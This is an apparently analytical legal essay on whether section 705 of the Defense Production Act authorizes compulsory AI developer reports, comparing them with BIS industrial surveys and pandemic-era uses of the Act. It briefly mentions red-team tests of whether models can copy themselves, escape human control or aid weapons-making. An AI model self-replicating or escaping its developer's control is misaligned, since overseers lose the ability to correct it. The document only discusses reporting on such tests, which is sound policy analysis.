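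The government would first have to show that models above the reporting threshold could substantially help people attack vital systems. This was largely a prediction when Biden signed the order in October 2023. By late 2026, leading models could find and exploit flaws in widely used software, so a judge would have little reason to dismiss the danger as speculative.

The next step, showing that developers' reports would help protect anything, is harder. Red-team results are the most likely to help. If a developer reports that an unreleased model can break into the software that runs water plants, officials can warn the utilities and arrange repairs before attackers get hold of the model.

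BIS did not design its 2024 draft rule to protect infrastructure. A developer that tested a model in May and released it in June might not have had to report the results until its July notice. A quarterly schedule suits a study of industrial capacity, but a rule meant to protect infrastructure should require companies to report their existing test results before they release a model. Collecting the locations of computing clusters is easy to justify as part of a capacity study, but it would do little to protect a power grid.

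A challenger could also quote the congressional findings in the 2009 text of the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, which refer to protecting and restoring critical infrastructure operations "under emergency conditions". That phrase might suggest that the Act does not cover routine monitoring, but it does not appear in section 702(14). The same findings also call for industrial preparedness "in the event of domestic or foreign threats", and officials have to prepare before such an event occurs.

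### Preparing for disasters and preventing terrorism

A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would threaten people more than infrastructure. Mehra describes national public health as a component of national defense, but the Act's current text mentions public health only in its definition of critical infrastructure, as one of the things that the loss of a vital system could harm. So a pathogen that left every vital system running would not clearly qualify, though one that overwhelmed the country's hospitals might.

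Emergency preparedness is a closer fit. Mehra thinks human-caused events probably include deliberate acts such as terrorism, sabotage and military attack, and points out that the Stafford Act mentions stockpiling materials, establishing warning systems and monitoring for the dangers of special weapons. An attack with an engineered pathogen would easily fit these concerns. The government might also argue that a model escaping its developer's control would be an "accidental" event. Mehra's reading of "accidental" supports the government less, because Mehra has in mind incidents such as industrial accidents and damage to vital facilities.

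The main obstacle is that the definition covers preparedness activities only if they are "conducted pursuant to" Title VI of the Stafford Act. The government would have to point to an actual activity, such as a Federal Emergency Management Agency plan for biological attacks, and not just a danger that Title VI could cover. It would also have to show that the planners needed developers' test results. Section 4.2 of Biden's order sent the reports to Commerce without connecting them to any such plan. A future order could make the connection in a sentence, if the plan existed and the agency would use the results.

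This obstacle does not apply to homeland security, because Congress did not tie that term to activities under another statute. The government would have to identify a program against terrorism and explain how the reports would help it. Tests of whether a model makes biological weapons easier to acquire fit such a program well, and BIS's notice described them as tests of what non-state actors could do. The connection to terrorism is weak for tests of whether a model can copy itself to other machines, unless officials can explain what terrorists would gain from that ability.

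Even a strong connection to terrorism would not be enough. Section 705 lets officials gather information to administer the Act or to study American industry, and a general interest in counterterrorism is neither. The government would still have to say what it might need industry to supply, such as vaccines, sensors or AI models that help defenders. An order that required reports only on which models were dangerous, with no plan to address supply, would be open to challenge on this ground even if everyone agreed that the danger fell within homeland security.

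### "Any directly related activity"

If frontier training did not fit any of the listed programs, the government could rely on the phrase "any directly related activity". Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the items before it, and Congress narrowed this one further with the word "directly". The government would therefore still need to show that the training run was closely connected to a listed program.

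Training a model under contract to a missile manufacturer is directly connected to national defense, while training a consumer chatbot that a defense contractor might one day adapt is only remotely connected. Most frontier training falls between these cases, because a developer can sell the same general model to consumers, businesses and governments.

In such cases, evidence that defense customers had already bought the developer's models would count for more than the developer's statements about the purpose of a particular run. But a government with that evidence could rely on military production and would hardly need the fallback phrase. The phrase is more useful for activities at the edge of a qualifying program, such as building a cluster to train a model for a defense customer. It would not make a data center's electricity use a program for energy production.

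### Whether the definition covers only tangible and immediate needs

Mehra's main objection rests on the definition as a whole, in which Mehra reads Congress as confining national defense to "tangible areas" such as military operations, energy production, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness, all tied to "immediate and foreseeable threats". Mehra argues that officials instead used the 2023 requirement to seek abstract knowledge, and seemed likely to use that knowledge to plan future regulation. In Mehra's view, a lawful order would need to address specific threats and tangible defense needs.

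The definition of "national defense" does not contain the word "tangible", and other parts of the Act count against limiting it to tangible things. The Act includes cyber systems in critical infrastructure. Its definition of "materials" includes technical information and services that accompany the use of goods, and in Justia's copy of the 2012 Code, "services" includes any effort needed to develop or use a critical technology item. The Act's findings also refer to supplying "materials and services for the national defense". An AI model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service than a good, but that does not put it outside the Act. The fact that the 2023 requirement sought knowledge is also a weak objection, because section 705 exists to collect it.

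Requiring an immediate threat would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the definition, which includes stockpiling and emergency preparedness. Governments do both for events that may never happen. "Foreseeable" is a more reasonable limit, and Mehra elsewhere accepts foreseeable emergencies as well as active ones. It would require the government to describe a particular danger or defense use and give some evidence for it. This test would rightly exclude questions about discrimination or job losses.

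Mehra and BIS disagree more sharply about competition with other countries. BIS cited Congress's finding that the competitiveness of American industry directly affects its ability to support the national defense. Mehra thinks general worries about technological competition are not enough, and adds that thresholds and disclosure duties would slow American developers down. Congress's finding makes competitiveness relevant but does not make every competitive industry a defense industry, so BIS was right to tie its argument to particular military products. Mehra's point about delay is mostly a policy argument, and it is hard to accept for a duty that BIS expected to take each company a few hundred hours a year.

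Mehra accepts that some orders to AI developers would be lawful, which narrows the dispute. One example is an order requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter hostile uses of AI, such as cyberattacks on defense networks or critical infrastructure. Such an order would be considerably more intrusive than a report, and section 705 would not authorize it. But if the Act permits orders about AI-aided attacks on infrastructure, those attacks are within national defense, and requiring information about them is not improper just because it is less demanding.

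### Whether there must be a shortage

The definition of "national defense" in section 702(14) does not mention scarcity, so it does not support Mehra's point that AI is not in short supply. A military space program would still be part of the national defense even if the country had plenty of rockets.

Congress did write a scarcity test in Title I of the Act. Before using that title to control how a material reaches the civilian market, the President must find that it is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense" (as quoted by the Congressional Research Service) and that the government could not otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting normal distribution. If "national defense" already implied scarcity, Congress would have had no reason to add "scarce".

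The difference makes sense. Congress wanted proof of scarcity for orders under Title I because they can take goods away from other customers, which a questionnaire doesn't do. Evidence of a possible shortage would still help the government, particularly for questions about clusters, because it would show that officials might have to allocate computing power in a crisis.

### The bill that would change the definition

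H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would amend both the definition of "national defense" and section 705. It would also extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031, and renumber much of it, so that section 705 would become section 305. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0. The Congressional Research Service dates that vote to April 15, 2026, while the bill tracker wtfvote.us, in *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), dates it to March 4 and gives April 15 as the date of the committee's report.

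The bill would expand the definition of national defense to include preparedness activity under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act, which lets the health secretary determine that a public health emergency exists. It would also add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" in general, without limiting them to emergencies the secretary has already declared. A test of whether a model helps novices make pathogens would then be much more clearly connected to national defense than it is now.

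The bill would give a challenger only weak support for arguing that the current definition excludes public health, because Congress often amends laws to clarify them and has not enacted this bill. Presidents of both parties also used the Act to respond to COVID-19 under the existing definition.

The changes to section 705 would mostly help companies:

| | Section 705 now | Under H.R. 7688 |
|---|---|---|
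| Information for administering the Act | "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" | "necessary" |
| Information for industry studies | Information "in order to perform" them | Information "essential to perform" them |
| Maximum fine for refusing to comply | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Maximum fine for breaching confidentiality | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Sensitive personal information | No specific ban | Officials may not use the section to obtain it |

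The Congressional Research Service's overview covers the fines and the limit on personal information but omits the new wording of the two grounds, which matters more for AI reports. At present, the government can argue that a question is appropriate and that the President has discretion to decide whether it is. Under the bill, it would have to show that the information was necessary, or essential to a study. The government could reply that in legal writing "necessary" often means little more than "useful", but a judge would notice that Congress had deliberately removed the easier alternative.

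Under this change, Commerce could justify some AI questions more easily than others. It could hardly study computing capacity without knowing where the large clusters are and how powerful they are. It would have much more trouble justifying a question like the one in BIS's 2024 draft about "other information" on safety, reliability or national security risks, because officials would struggle to show that information is essential if they cannot describe it in advance.

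Other parts of the bill would help the government. The bill would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to analyze how new technologies affect activities essential to the national defense, and would direct it to consider AI. That would be modest evidence that Congress regards AI as a defense subject. The bill would limit priority orders under Title I to declared emergencies and disasters, but would not limit collecting information in this way. Anyone bringing a civil challenge to an action under the Act would have to do so in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

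None of this was law as of December 7, 2026. No senator had introduced a companion bill by August 13, according to the Congressional Research Service. The proposal's sponsor, Representative Warren Davidson, had also offered it in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill, in *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed the defense bill 216 to 212 in July, with a reauthorization of the Act through 2031 attached, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). The article does not give the wording of the reauthorization, but it probably came from Davidson's text.

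Senate Democrats were then blocking the Senate's version over the war with Iran and increased defense spending. The September stopgap extended the Act's end date without adopting the new definition. If the final defense bill includes Davidson's text, Commerce will more easily show that questions about biological risks concern the national defense, but it will have more difficulty showing that it needs the answers.

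## How section 705 surveys have been used in peacetime

Judges often treat officials' long-standing use of a statute as evidence of what it allows. For section 705, that evidence consists mostly of industrial base surveys. The Bureau of Industry and Security has carried out more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects from healthcare products to rocket propulsion, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* on two surveys about computer chips. These surveys are good precedents for compelling firms to answer questions in peacetime, including questions about their security and their plans. They are much weaker precedents for requiring firms to keep reporting indefinitely or to hand over safety test results.

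### How a survey runs

BIS usually starts a survey when another agency asks for one. Its 2024 Federal Register notice lists the Defense Department, the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA among the agencies that make such requests. For example, according to a summary by COGR, an association of research universities, Congress required NASA to have the civil space industry assessed, and NASA turned to BIS so that firms would have to reply.

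BIS then prepares a questionnaire. Most questionnaires cover production, suppliers, finances, research, employment, investment, export controls and the industry's competitive outlook. Some add a few questions to suit the agency that asked for the study. *A DPA for the 21st Century* (Baker 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also mentions questions about customers, business strategy and data security.

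Agencies normally need approval from the White House budget office before they send the same questions to many firms. BIS has a standing approval for its whole survey program, which lets it finish studies sooner, according to a 2025 notice in the Federal Register. Another notice from that year estimates that 28,000 respondents spend 8 to 14 hours each on the surveys, for a total of 308,000 hours a year.

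The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes to each firm it has chosen to survey. In its *Air Force Distribution Letter*, BIS told firms in the Air Force's supply chain to download a spreadsheet and return it within 30 days, as federal law required. Its form for suppliers of strategic materials, the *Defense Industrial Base Assessment*, listed the penalties for not responding: a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 705 itself applies those penalties only to willful failures.

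In practice BIS is more accommodating than the warning suggests. In the chip surveys, BIS accepted estimates and did not expect firms to ask their suppliers for missing data. It often returned a first reply with corrections and extended the deadline. A firm was finished only when BIS certified its response as complete.

BIS keeps survey answers confidential and normally publishes only combined figures, in an assessment of the industry. In 2015 it put its survey procedures into regulations to make compliance easier (Federal Register, 2015). Baker reports that BIS received only two public comments on that regulation. Industry evidently saw little reason to oppose the surveys as BIS then ran them.

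### The closest precedents

#### Earlier studies of AI and communications technology

Commerce assessed the American AI sector in a 1994 industrial base study, almost thirty years before Biden's order. That weakens any claim that AI is too remote from defense production for Commerce to study, but it does not show that AI companies had to respond. Neither Baker nor Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, says how many firms were involved or describes the study as compulsory, and Commerce can also base an assessment on voluntary replies and public information.

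Bullock also cites a more recent study, an assessment of the American information and communications technology industry's supply chains that BIS finished in February 2022. It was a peacetime study of a largely commercial industry, and its subject is close to AI hardware. But here too, the government would need to show that BIS used its compulsory powers for the study before citing it as a precedent for a compulsory report.

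#### The chip surveys

Two surveys of the chip industry are much better precedents, because BIS made both mandatory under section 705. The first covered organizations that design, make or distribute microelectronics in the United States. Congress had ordered it in the defense authorization act for 2021 and told the Commerce Department to use section 705.

Congress told Commerce to use the power it already had under section 705, which suggests that Congress considered the section adequate for a broad peacetime survey of a high-technology industry. A challenger might argue that a special instruction from Congress shows that section 705 was not enough by itself, but the instruction did not give Commerce any new power to ask questions.

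The other survey, in 2024, covered "mature-node" chips, older types that manufacturers still use in large numbers. Commerce asked how American companies obtained these chips, directly and indirectly, because factories in China were rapidly expanding production. BIS sent the survey to important companies that made or sold products containing chips and worked in sectors that supported national security and critical infrastructure. It also required answers from organizations that designed or supplied mature-node chips made in China. The survey took 12 to 16 hours to complete on average, and BIS described it as a one-time collection.

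This precedent helps the government in two ways. The survey went to the chips' users as well as their makers, so an industrial base study can also cover companies that depend on a technology. It also addressed a danger that had not fully arrived, the "growing risk" that Chinese chips would flood the American market and make it impossible to secure supply through domestic production. Mehra objects that Biden used the Act against dangers from AI that had not yet appeared, but Commerce's chip survey also looked ahead. However, Commerce was worried about supply, the Act's traditional subject, while many of the dangers in Biden's order concerned what a model might do.

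#### The additive manufacturing survey

BIS was still using surveys this way in late 2026. On November 16, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on additive manufacturing, or industrial 3D printing. They wanted to identify which costs and delays in qualification, the process of proving that a printed part is fit for use, were holding back the technology across the defense industrial base.

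The survey resembles AI reporting in that it covers a new technology that defense manufacturers have yet to adopt fully. BIS made a similar argument about foundation models in 2024. Qualification also involves testing a product's reliability, but the survey's announced purpose is to find out why qualification is slow and expensive, not to collect each manufacturer's test results.

#### Surveys that asked about security

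Biden's order asked how developers protected their training runs and model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security had asked other industries similar questions. Its questionnaire for Air Force suppliers, *Air Force Supply Chain*, has separate sections on "cyber stature" and "physical stature", alongside the usual ones on employment, finances and mergers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Critical Facility Survey* has a section on security procedures.

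These forms are good evidence that Commerce regards a supplier's security as part of its capacity to support the national defense. They provide stronger support for asking security questions of AI developers that sell to the government than of those that do not, because the Air Force questionnaire went only to suppliers and others in their supply chain. But the mature-node survey shows that BIS also surveys companies that are not military contractors.

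The civil space survey is a smaller precedent. COGR passed on special instructions for universities, so BIS was evidently prepared to include them. A university or nonprofit laboratory with a reportable training run would struggle to argue that industrial surveys cover only businesses.

### President Bush's objection in 1992

Opponents of peacetime reporting can quote President George H. W. Bush, who objected to using section 705 to collect industrial base data from American companies. He raised the objection on October 28, 1992, when he signed a law reviving the Defense Production Act, which had expired that March. In *Statement on Signing the Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992*, Bush (1992) wrote that collecting the data would "intrude inappropriately in peacetime" into the lives of people who owned and worked in those businesses. He added that the intrusion was unnecessary for national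 defense and inconsistent with those people's liberties.

Bush's objection applied only to a database on the defense industrial base, which a new section 722 of the Act required the government to build. In his statement, he told agencies not to use subpoenas, search warrants or "other intrusive techniques" under section 705 for that database without the President's specific approval, and to ask companies for voluntary answers instead. He expressly allowed agencies to keep using section 705 for other programs and other parts of the Act.

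Bullock and Baker quote the objection without mentioning that permission, which makes it look like a general condemnation of peacetime surveys. Agencies did not treat it that way. BIS went on conducting mandatory peacetime surveys for decades.

A signing statement is also weak evidence of what a statute means. The President signs a bill after Congress has passed it, so the statement cannot show what Congress intended. A President can use one to instruct agencies, but a later President can change the instruction. Biden's order would arguably have satisfied even the original condition, because the President had personally told Commerce to require the reports.

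Bush accepted that section 705 permitted officials to issue subpoenas, inspect premises and require reports for the database, but objected to the use of these powers on policy grounds. This part of what Bush wrote helps the government, because it is close to an admission that the power existed in peacetime.

Congress did not share Bush's reluctance. The same 1992 law raised the maximum fine for defying section 705 from $1,000 to $10,000, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. In 2003 Congress added the sentence on industry studies, with no exception for peacetime. A judge would follow that amendment over Bush's statement if the two conflicted.

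The statement still has some value to a challenger as history, because it shows that compulsory collection in peacetime troubled a President who was not generally hostile to the Act and who praised its other powers in the same document. In another statement, held by the George H. W. Bush Presidential Library, Bush made much the same complaint about a power to collect industrial data in that year's defense authorization bill, calling the power "overbroad". These objections could make a judge more willing to ask why the government needs compulsory reports, but they do not supply a legal limit that Congress left out.

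### How the 2023 requirement compares

The 2023 reporting requirement had more in common with ordinary surveys on some points than on others.

| | Ordinary industrial base survey | 2023 reporting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Once, though BIS may repeat it | Continuing |
| Period covered | Mainly the present and recent past, with some forecasts | Current and planned training |
| Firms covered | Often hundreds | Between zero and 15, by BIS's 2024 estimate |
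| Subject | Production, suppliers, finances, research and sometimes security | Training, computing clusters, security and safety tests |
| Use of the answers | The requesting agency's planning, and a published assessment | Federal policy on AI, with no published assessment required |

#### One-time or continuing

Although the order called for continuing reports, the only collection BIS is known to have carried out under it was the one-time survey of January 2024. That survey fits the historical pattern fairly well, but the quarterly reporting requirement BIS later proposed does not. In its chip survey, BIS answered "No" when asked whether the collection was annual or repeated, adding only that it might have to carry out similar assessments in the future.

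BIS planned to collect the quarterly AI reports under its standing approval for surveys. The 2025 Federal Register notice on that approval lists the frequency of the surveys as "On Occasion", which does not describe a quarterly report well.

The proposed duty would also have changed who had to act first. In an ordinary survey, BIS chooses the firms and writes to them, though it also invites firms that received no letter but think they should take part to get in touch. Under the quarterly rule, a developer would have had to track its own computation, recognize that it had crossed a threshold and notify BIS without being asked. A company could much more easily overlook this duty than a letter with a 30-day deadline.

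The burden on each company would also have been greater. BIS estimated at least 333 hours a year per company, about 30 times the average for a respondent to its ordinary surveys. In total, the addition was less than 2 percent of the program's 308,000 hours. Large developers could easily have spared the time, so the per-company estimate is better evidence of how closely BIS meant to follow them than of hardship.

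#### Present capacity or future plans

BIS has used section 705 surveys to ask chip companies for forecasts, and it routinely asks about investment and competitive outlook. A challenger would therefore have less success arguing that the surveys never cover future activity. Defense planners need to know what an industry will be able to make in a few years, and a company's investment plans are often the best evidence of that.

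The AI questions were more specific, however. BIS tells survey respondents that it understands their forecasts are speculative and will combine them with other firms' answers. A notice that one developer plans to start a particular training run before October is useful mainly because it identifies the developer and the run. The government could defend requiring such a notice by noting that a single frontier run may represent a large share of the industry's new capacity. That is true, but it makes the report more like advance notice of a company's project than an ordinary forecast.

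#### A whole industry or a few firms

The small number of companies does not by itself disqualify the AI reports as an industry study. Some industries have very few producers, and BIS could argue that its computation thresholds identified the companies able to supply the most capable models.

A study of the AI industry would normally include not just the few companies at the frontier but also chip supply, skilled workers and smaller developers that might replace a failed supplier. The part of the order on clusters covered some of these topics, but the part on models applied only to the frontier companies and left out their potential competitors.

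BIS would also have trouble publishing the kind of assessment that its surveys normally produce. With fewer than 15 developers responding, rivals could often work out individual answers from the totals, which is much harder when a survey covers 500 manufacturers.

#### Supply data or safety results

The biggest difference in subject matter is the demand for red-team results. None of the earlier surveys described above required firms to report tests of whether their products could escape human control or help someone make a weapon. The government could call these questions industry-specific additions, since BIS says some surveys include a few non-standard questions. But the test results were one of three main subjects for developers in the 2023 requirement, which is more than a few added questions.

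The government has a better precedent for asking about reliability tests, because any study of defense suppliers may cover whether their products work. A future order limited to questions about failures that would matter to a defense customer would be much closer in subject to past surveys.

#### Who uses the answers

Biden's order sent the reports to the federal government without naming a defense agency that had asked for them. This is unusual but probably not important, because Executive Order 13603 makes Commerce itself responsible for assessing the industrial base and recommending ways to improve its competitiveness. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained this when it sought renewed approval for its surveys in 2025. BIS also presented its mature-node chip survey as Commerce's own inquiry, with no partner agency.

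How the government uses each company's answers matters more. BIS assured chip companies that their individual responses would not affect their eligibility for government funding. But in its Federal Register notice on AI, BIS said that developers' answers would help it determine which models were secure enough for products essential to the national defense. It would have been judging individual companies' products as well as studying an industry. That is easier to justify for a defense supplier than for a developer that does not want to become one.

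### Whether unusual means unlawful

Bullock calls the indefinite duty to report unusual, because past surveys did not create "semipermanent" institutions for gathering information, but does not conclude that it was illegal. The history supports this description of the surveys, but the idea of continuing assessment is not new to the Act. Congress declared in the *Defense Production Act Amendments of 1992* that agencies responsible for defense acquisition should "continuously assess" whether domestic industry could meet defense needs, in peacetime as well as during mobilization. The database that troubled Bush was to include a "systematic continuous procedure" for collecting and analyzing information. The *Defense Production Act* as amended in 2009 still contains the instruction to assess industry continuously. BIS used similar language in 2024 when it said that advances in AI required an "ongoing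 assessment".

This evidence helps the government because it shows that continuous collection is compatible with the Act's purpose, but it does not show that every company must send a report each quarter. Congress addressed the policy to agencies, and an agency can assess an industry continuously by sending occasional surveys and studying other information between them. The policy also concerns agencies responsible for defense acquisition, which is not BIS's main work.

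The Act contains one standing duty that resembles the AI requirement. It concerns "offsets", the benefits an arms exporter promises a foreign buyer in return for a sale, such as making some of the parts in the buyer's country. In 1992 Congress required American firms to report arms sales that involved offset agreements worth more than $5 million. The duty is now in section 723, and firms report both new agreements and the transactions that fulfill them on the Bureau of Industry and Security's form *Offsets in Military Exports*. As under the AI rule, a firm has to recognize that it has crossed a threshold and report without waiting for a questionnaire.

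The government can say this example shows that continuing reports are a familiar way of monitoring the industrial base. A challenger can answer that Congress created the offset duty itself, chose the threshold and told the Commerce Secretary to write the regulations. Congress might seem to have had little reason to do so if section 705 already allowed officials to impose such duties. The government's best reply is that section 705 permits officials to collect information but doesn't require them to, and Congress wanted to make sure they collected this information. That reply is persuasive, but the government still lacks an example of officials creating a comparable duty under section 705 alone.

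An agency does not lose a power by leaving it unused, and it may not have needed a lasting rule before. The government can argue that AI created that need because training moves quickly. A survey of steel mills may remain useful for years, but a developer with a large enough cluster can finish a reportable training run in about a month, so an annual survey would often describe the run only after the model's release. The reports BIS proposed would also have built on its first survey, with companies that had already answered it reporting only changes and additions.

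In 2021, before Biden's order made the issue partisan, Baker thought officials could use section 705 to collect information about AI research and forecast breakthroughs. Baker described the authority as clear and strong, but predicted controversy if the government used it beyond traditional defense companies. Baker urged policymakers to settle the limits in advance, by amending the statute if they thought it went too far.

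The reports are therefore unlikely to be unlawful just because they recur. BIS could send a new survey every year, and perhaps every quarter, so a challenger would have to explain why a single rule with the same schedule exceeded the statute. The challenger has a stronger argument from past practice when the reports' other differences are considered too. A quarterly inquiry into the safety of a few named companies' products looks less like a study of industrial capacity than a survey of 500 manufacturers does. A judge could use that contrast as evidence that the government's real purpose was to supervise those companies, even though no single feature of the reports was forbidden.

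## What COVID-era and later uses of the Act do and do not prove

Officials have used section 705 itself fairly modestly, as in industrial base surveys. Since 2020, Presidents have used the Act's other powers much more boldly, to get ventilators built, keep meat plants open and restart an oil pipeline. A government defending AI reporting requirements would want to cite those uses because they depend on the same definition of "national defense" and help show that it is broad. They are much less useful for showing that officials may demand a particular kind of information.

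### What Presidents did, and under which title

Almost all of the recent uses fall under Title I or Title III. Title I's priorities power lets the President make a supplier fill one order ahead of others, and its allocation power lets him distribute materials, services and facilities on conditions he chooses. Title I also lets him require a company to accept a contract. Title III lets him pay companies to add capacity.

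| Year | Use | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Ventilators from General Motors, General Electric and others; N95 masks from companies such as 3M | I |
| 2020 | Executive Order 13917, to keep meat-processing plants open | I |
| 2020–21 | Priority for materials needed to make COVID-19 vaccines | I |
| 2022 | Priority for infant formula makers when they bought key ingredients | I |
| 2023 | Domestic manufacture of essential drugs | III |
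| March 2026 | Order to restart an oil pipeline in California | I |
| October 2026 | Up to $150 million for refineries and other petroleum facilities | III |

None of these uses is a precedent for section 705. President Trump's orders of March 2020 delegated the section 705 power to two more departments, but that does not show that anyone used it. Mehra reviews the main pandemic uses and mentions no compulsory demand for information, and no example has come to light elsewhere. Any such demand would probably resemble an ordinary survey, such as a questionnaire asking mask makers about their stocks, which would do little to show whether Commerce can require quarterly reports on safety tests.

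### The argument from practice

Sources with different politics agree that Presidents have read the Act broadly. In March 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued *Preemptive Effect of Defense Production Act Order on State Law* (2026). Quoting its 1982 opinion, the office wrote that the Act "is not an 'emergency' statute" and that the President can use it before any danger arrives. The Roosevelt Institute (2026), a progressive think tank, also describes the Act as not limited to wartime or military operations. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) criticizes the Act's growth into a general-purpose tool that administrations of both parties have used to subsidize favored industries.

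This practice bears on section 705 in two ways. First, Congress defined "national defense" once for the whole Act, so a judge who accepts that the term covers infant formula ingredients could hardly exclude AI models that the armed forces use. Second, section 705 lets officials collect information to administer the Act, and the more they can do under Title I, the more there is to administer. For example, if the Energy Secretary can order a company to run a pipeline, he can surely require it to report how much oil is flowing.

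Congress granted the power to make companies produce goods separately from the power to make them answer questions, and it attached different conditions to each. The government might also argue that a President who can make a company build ventilators can certainly make one answer questions, but the first power does not include the second, just as a city's power to force the sale of a house to build a road does not include a right to search the house.

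One of the better precedents for AI long predates the pandemic. According to Mehra, President Ronald Reagan used the Act for research into mining rare earth minerals and to develop fiber optics and microelectronics for military equipment such as Army helicopters. Mehra does not object to this peacetime use of the Act for advanced technology. But Reagan was developing parts for identifiable weapons, and Biden's order left out that kind of link.

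### How closely these uses resemble AI reporting

In every case in the table, the President wanted more of something. The infant formula shortage, for example, began when Abbott Nutrition closed a plant because of contamination. President Biden used the Act to replace the lost supply, while contamination remained a matter for the Food and Drug Administration under laws that Congress wrote for that purpose. A report on whether an AI model helps people make pathogens is closer to the contamination problem than to the shortage.

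The pandemic orders concerned supply, so the government cannot cite them as examples of using the Act to check whether a product is dangerous. It could cite them to support questions about computing clusters, which also concern supply. The lack of a shortage does not make requiring AI reports unlawful, because section 705 does not require one.

Several of the uses also took place during declared emergencies. Trump declared one over COVID-19 in March 2020 and another over energy in January 2025, more than a year before the pipeline order. Section 705 does not require a declared emergency, just as it does not require a shortage. But a judge drawing inferences from past practice would notice that Presidents had mostly used compulsion during obvious crises.

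The October 2026 refinery money is further from a crisis use in one respect, since the Department of Energy promised that it would lower prices for families as well as strengthen national defense. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) described it as the administration's latest effort to bring down fuel prices. The formal basis was a presidential determination that petroleum production, refining and logistics are essential to national defense. A government defending AI reports could argue from this that an order may also serve consumers if it has a real defense purpose. However, the refinery program offers money to companies that want it, so hardly anyone has a reason to sue, and the absence of a successful challenge proves very little.

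#### Mehra's three unlawful uses

The argument from practice also assumes that the practice was lawful. Mehra accepts the orders for ventilators, masks and vaccines but thinks Presidents exceeded the Act on three occasions:

- Trump's order on meat plants, because disruption in one part of a diverse food industry did not threaten national defense;
- Biden's orders on infant formula, because many families could buy store brands instead;
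- Biden's use of the Act in January 2021, in Executive Order 14001, to fund a long-term manufacturing strategy and planning for future pandemics, because those threats had not yet emerged.

By contrast, Mehra considers the vaccine orders justified because no alternative remedy was known to prevent or combat COVID-19.

Mehra's test sensibly distinguishes a serious shortage from an inconvenience, but it is hard to find in the statute. The definition of "national defense" does not depend on whether consumers could buy a substitute. The point about meat is also factually debatable, since a shortage across a whole sector in every state at once is more than a local problem.

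The third example is the closest to AI reporting, because Biden was preparing for a danger that might never occur. Mehra's objection is also weakest here, because the definition includes stockpiling and emergency preparedness. Mehra's narrower complaint, that the Act does not broadly authorize coordinating plans among federal agencies, may be right. But a President hardly needs a statute to tell his own agencies to make plans, while he does need one to compel a private company to report.

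The government could make its case without any of the three disputed examples. If even a leading critic accepts that Presidents lawfully used the Act to speed up vaccines, the current definition must cover some threats to public health. That would help Commerce justify questions about biological weapons.

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and smaller government, argues in *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* that missile parts, ventilators and "even infant formula" have a clearer connection to national defense than AI does. It considers both Biden's AI order and the Title III program for drugs overreach. It argued that AI was a long way from designing weapons because a $5 million prize for matching a gold medalist at the Math Olympiad remained unclaimed, but AI models reached that standard in 2025. The group also describes the AI order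 as a "backdoor licensing regime", although a developer that reported its results didn't need anyone's permission to continue.

### What the courts have decided

Few of these uses reached a court, and the rulings are of limited help because the companies usually welcomed the President's order. Two federal trial judges considered the meat-plant order in suits against Tyson Foods, one in Tennessee in 2021 and one in Texas in 2022. The Office of Legal Counsel reports that the Texas judge held that the allocation power let the President require the plants to stay open, and that this overrode state law on liability for injuries. Tyson benefited from the order as protection against the people suing it, and was not resisting it.

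The same is true of *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), an older appeals court decision that the office quotes. The court wrote that Congress meant to give the executive branch "great flexibility" in setting priorities for defense. The aircraft maker relied on that flexibility to explain why the airline's planes were late.

#### The California pipeline

The fullest recent test concerns Sable Offshore, an oil company that wanted to restart its pipeline near Santa Barbara and asked the government to order it to do so. The pipeline had been closed since a spill in 2015, and California was blocking the restart. On March 13, 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright directed the company to resume operations. The Energy Department justified the order in *Secretary Wright Directs Sable Offshore to Restore the Santa Ynez Unit* (2026) by saying that California's policies had left the region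 and American military forces dependent on foreign oil.

Judges have disagreed about the order's effect. In April, a California state judge held that it did not override state regulations, according to the Miami Herald. In July, federal judge Dolly Gee dismissed Sable's suit against Santa Barbara County (Goldberg, 2026, *Feds Gain Ground In Energy Permit Turf War With States*). Gee read Title I as being about prioritizing some contracts over others, and Sable had not identified any contract that would have to be delayed.

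A month later another federal judge, Stephen Wilson, took a much broader view and refused to shut the pipeline. He explained that letting states veto such orders would "neuter the force of the act", Legal Newsline reports. But he made Sable pay about $1.5 million for restarting the pipeline in breach of an earlier court settlement. California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which is not known to have ruled.

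Wilson's ruling helps a government that wants to use the Act broadly in peacetime, but only part of it would apply to AI. Congress included energy production in the definition of "national defense" and gave the President a specific Title I power to maximize domestic energy supplies, but it did neither for AI. The main dispute was also about whether a federal order displaces state law, an issue that a demand for reports would not usually raise.

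The case does show that a President's own view of the Act may carry little weight. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer whom Goldberg interviewed, argued that the government's reading deserved no deference after *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Judges may still respect an interpretation that officials adopted soon after a law passed and have held ever since. The pandemic orders came 70 years after the Act, so they are poor candidates for that respect. Some of the BIS surveys are better candidates because they have been used regularly for decades.

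### Whether Congress approved by renewing the Act

The government could also argue that Congress knew how Presidents were using the Act and kept renewing it. Judges sometimes accept such arguments when Congress re-enacts a statute that officials or courts have interpreted in a settled way. If legislators had thought the pandemic orders outrageous, they could have stopped them. According to the historian Bell, the Act originally needed renewing every year, and Congress altered and limited its powers even during the Korean War.

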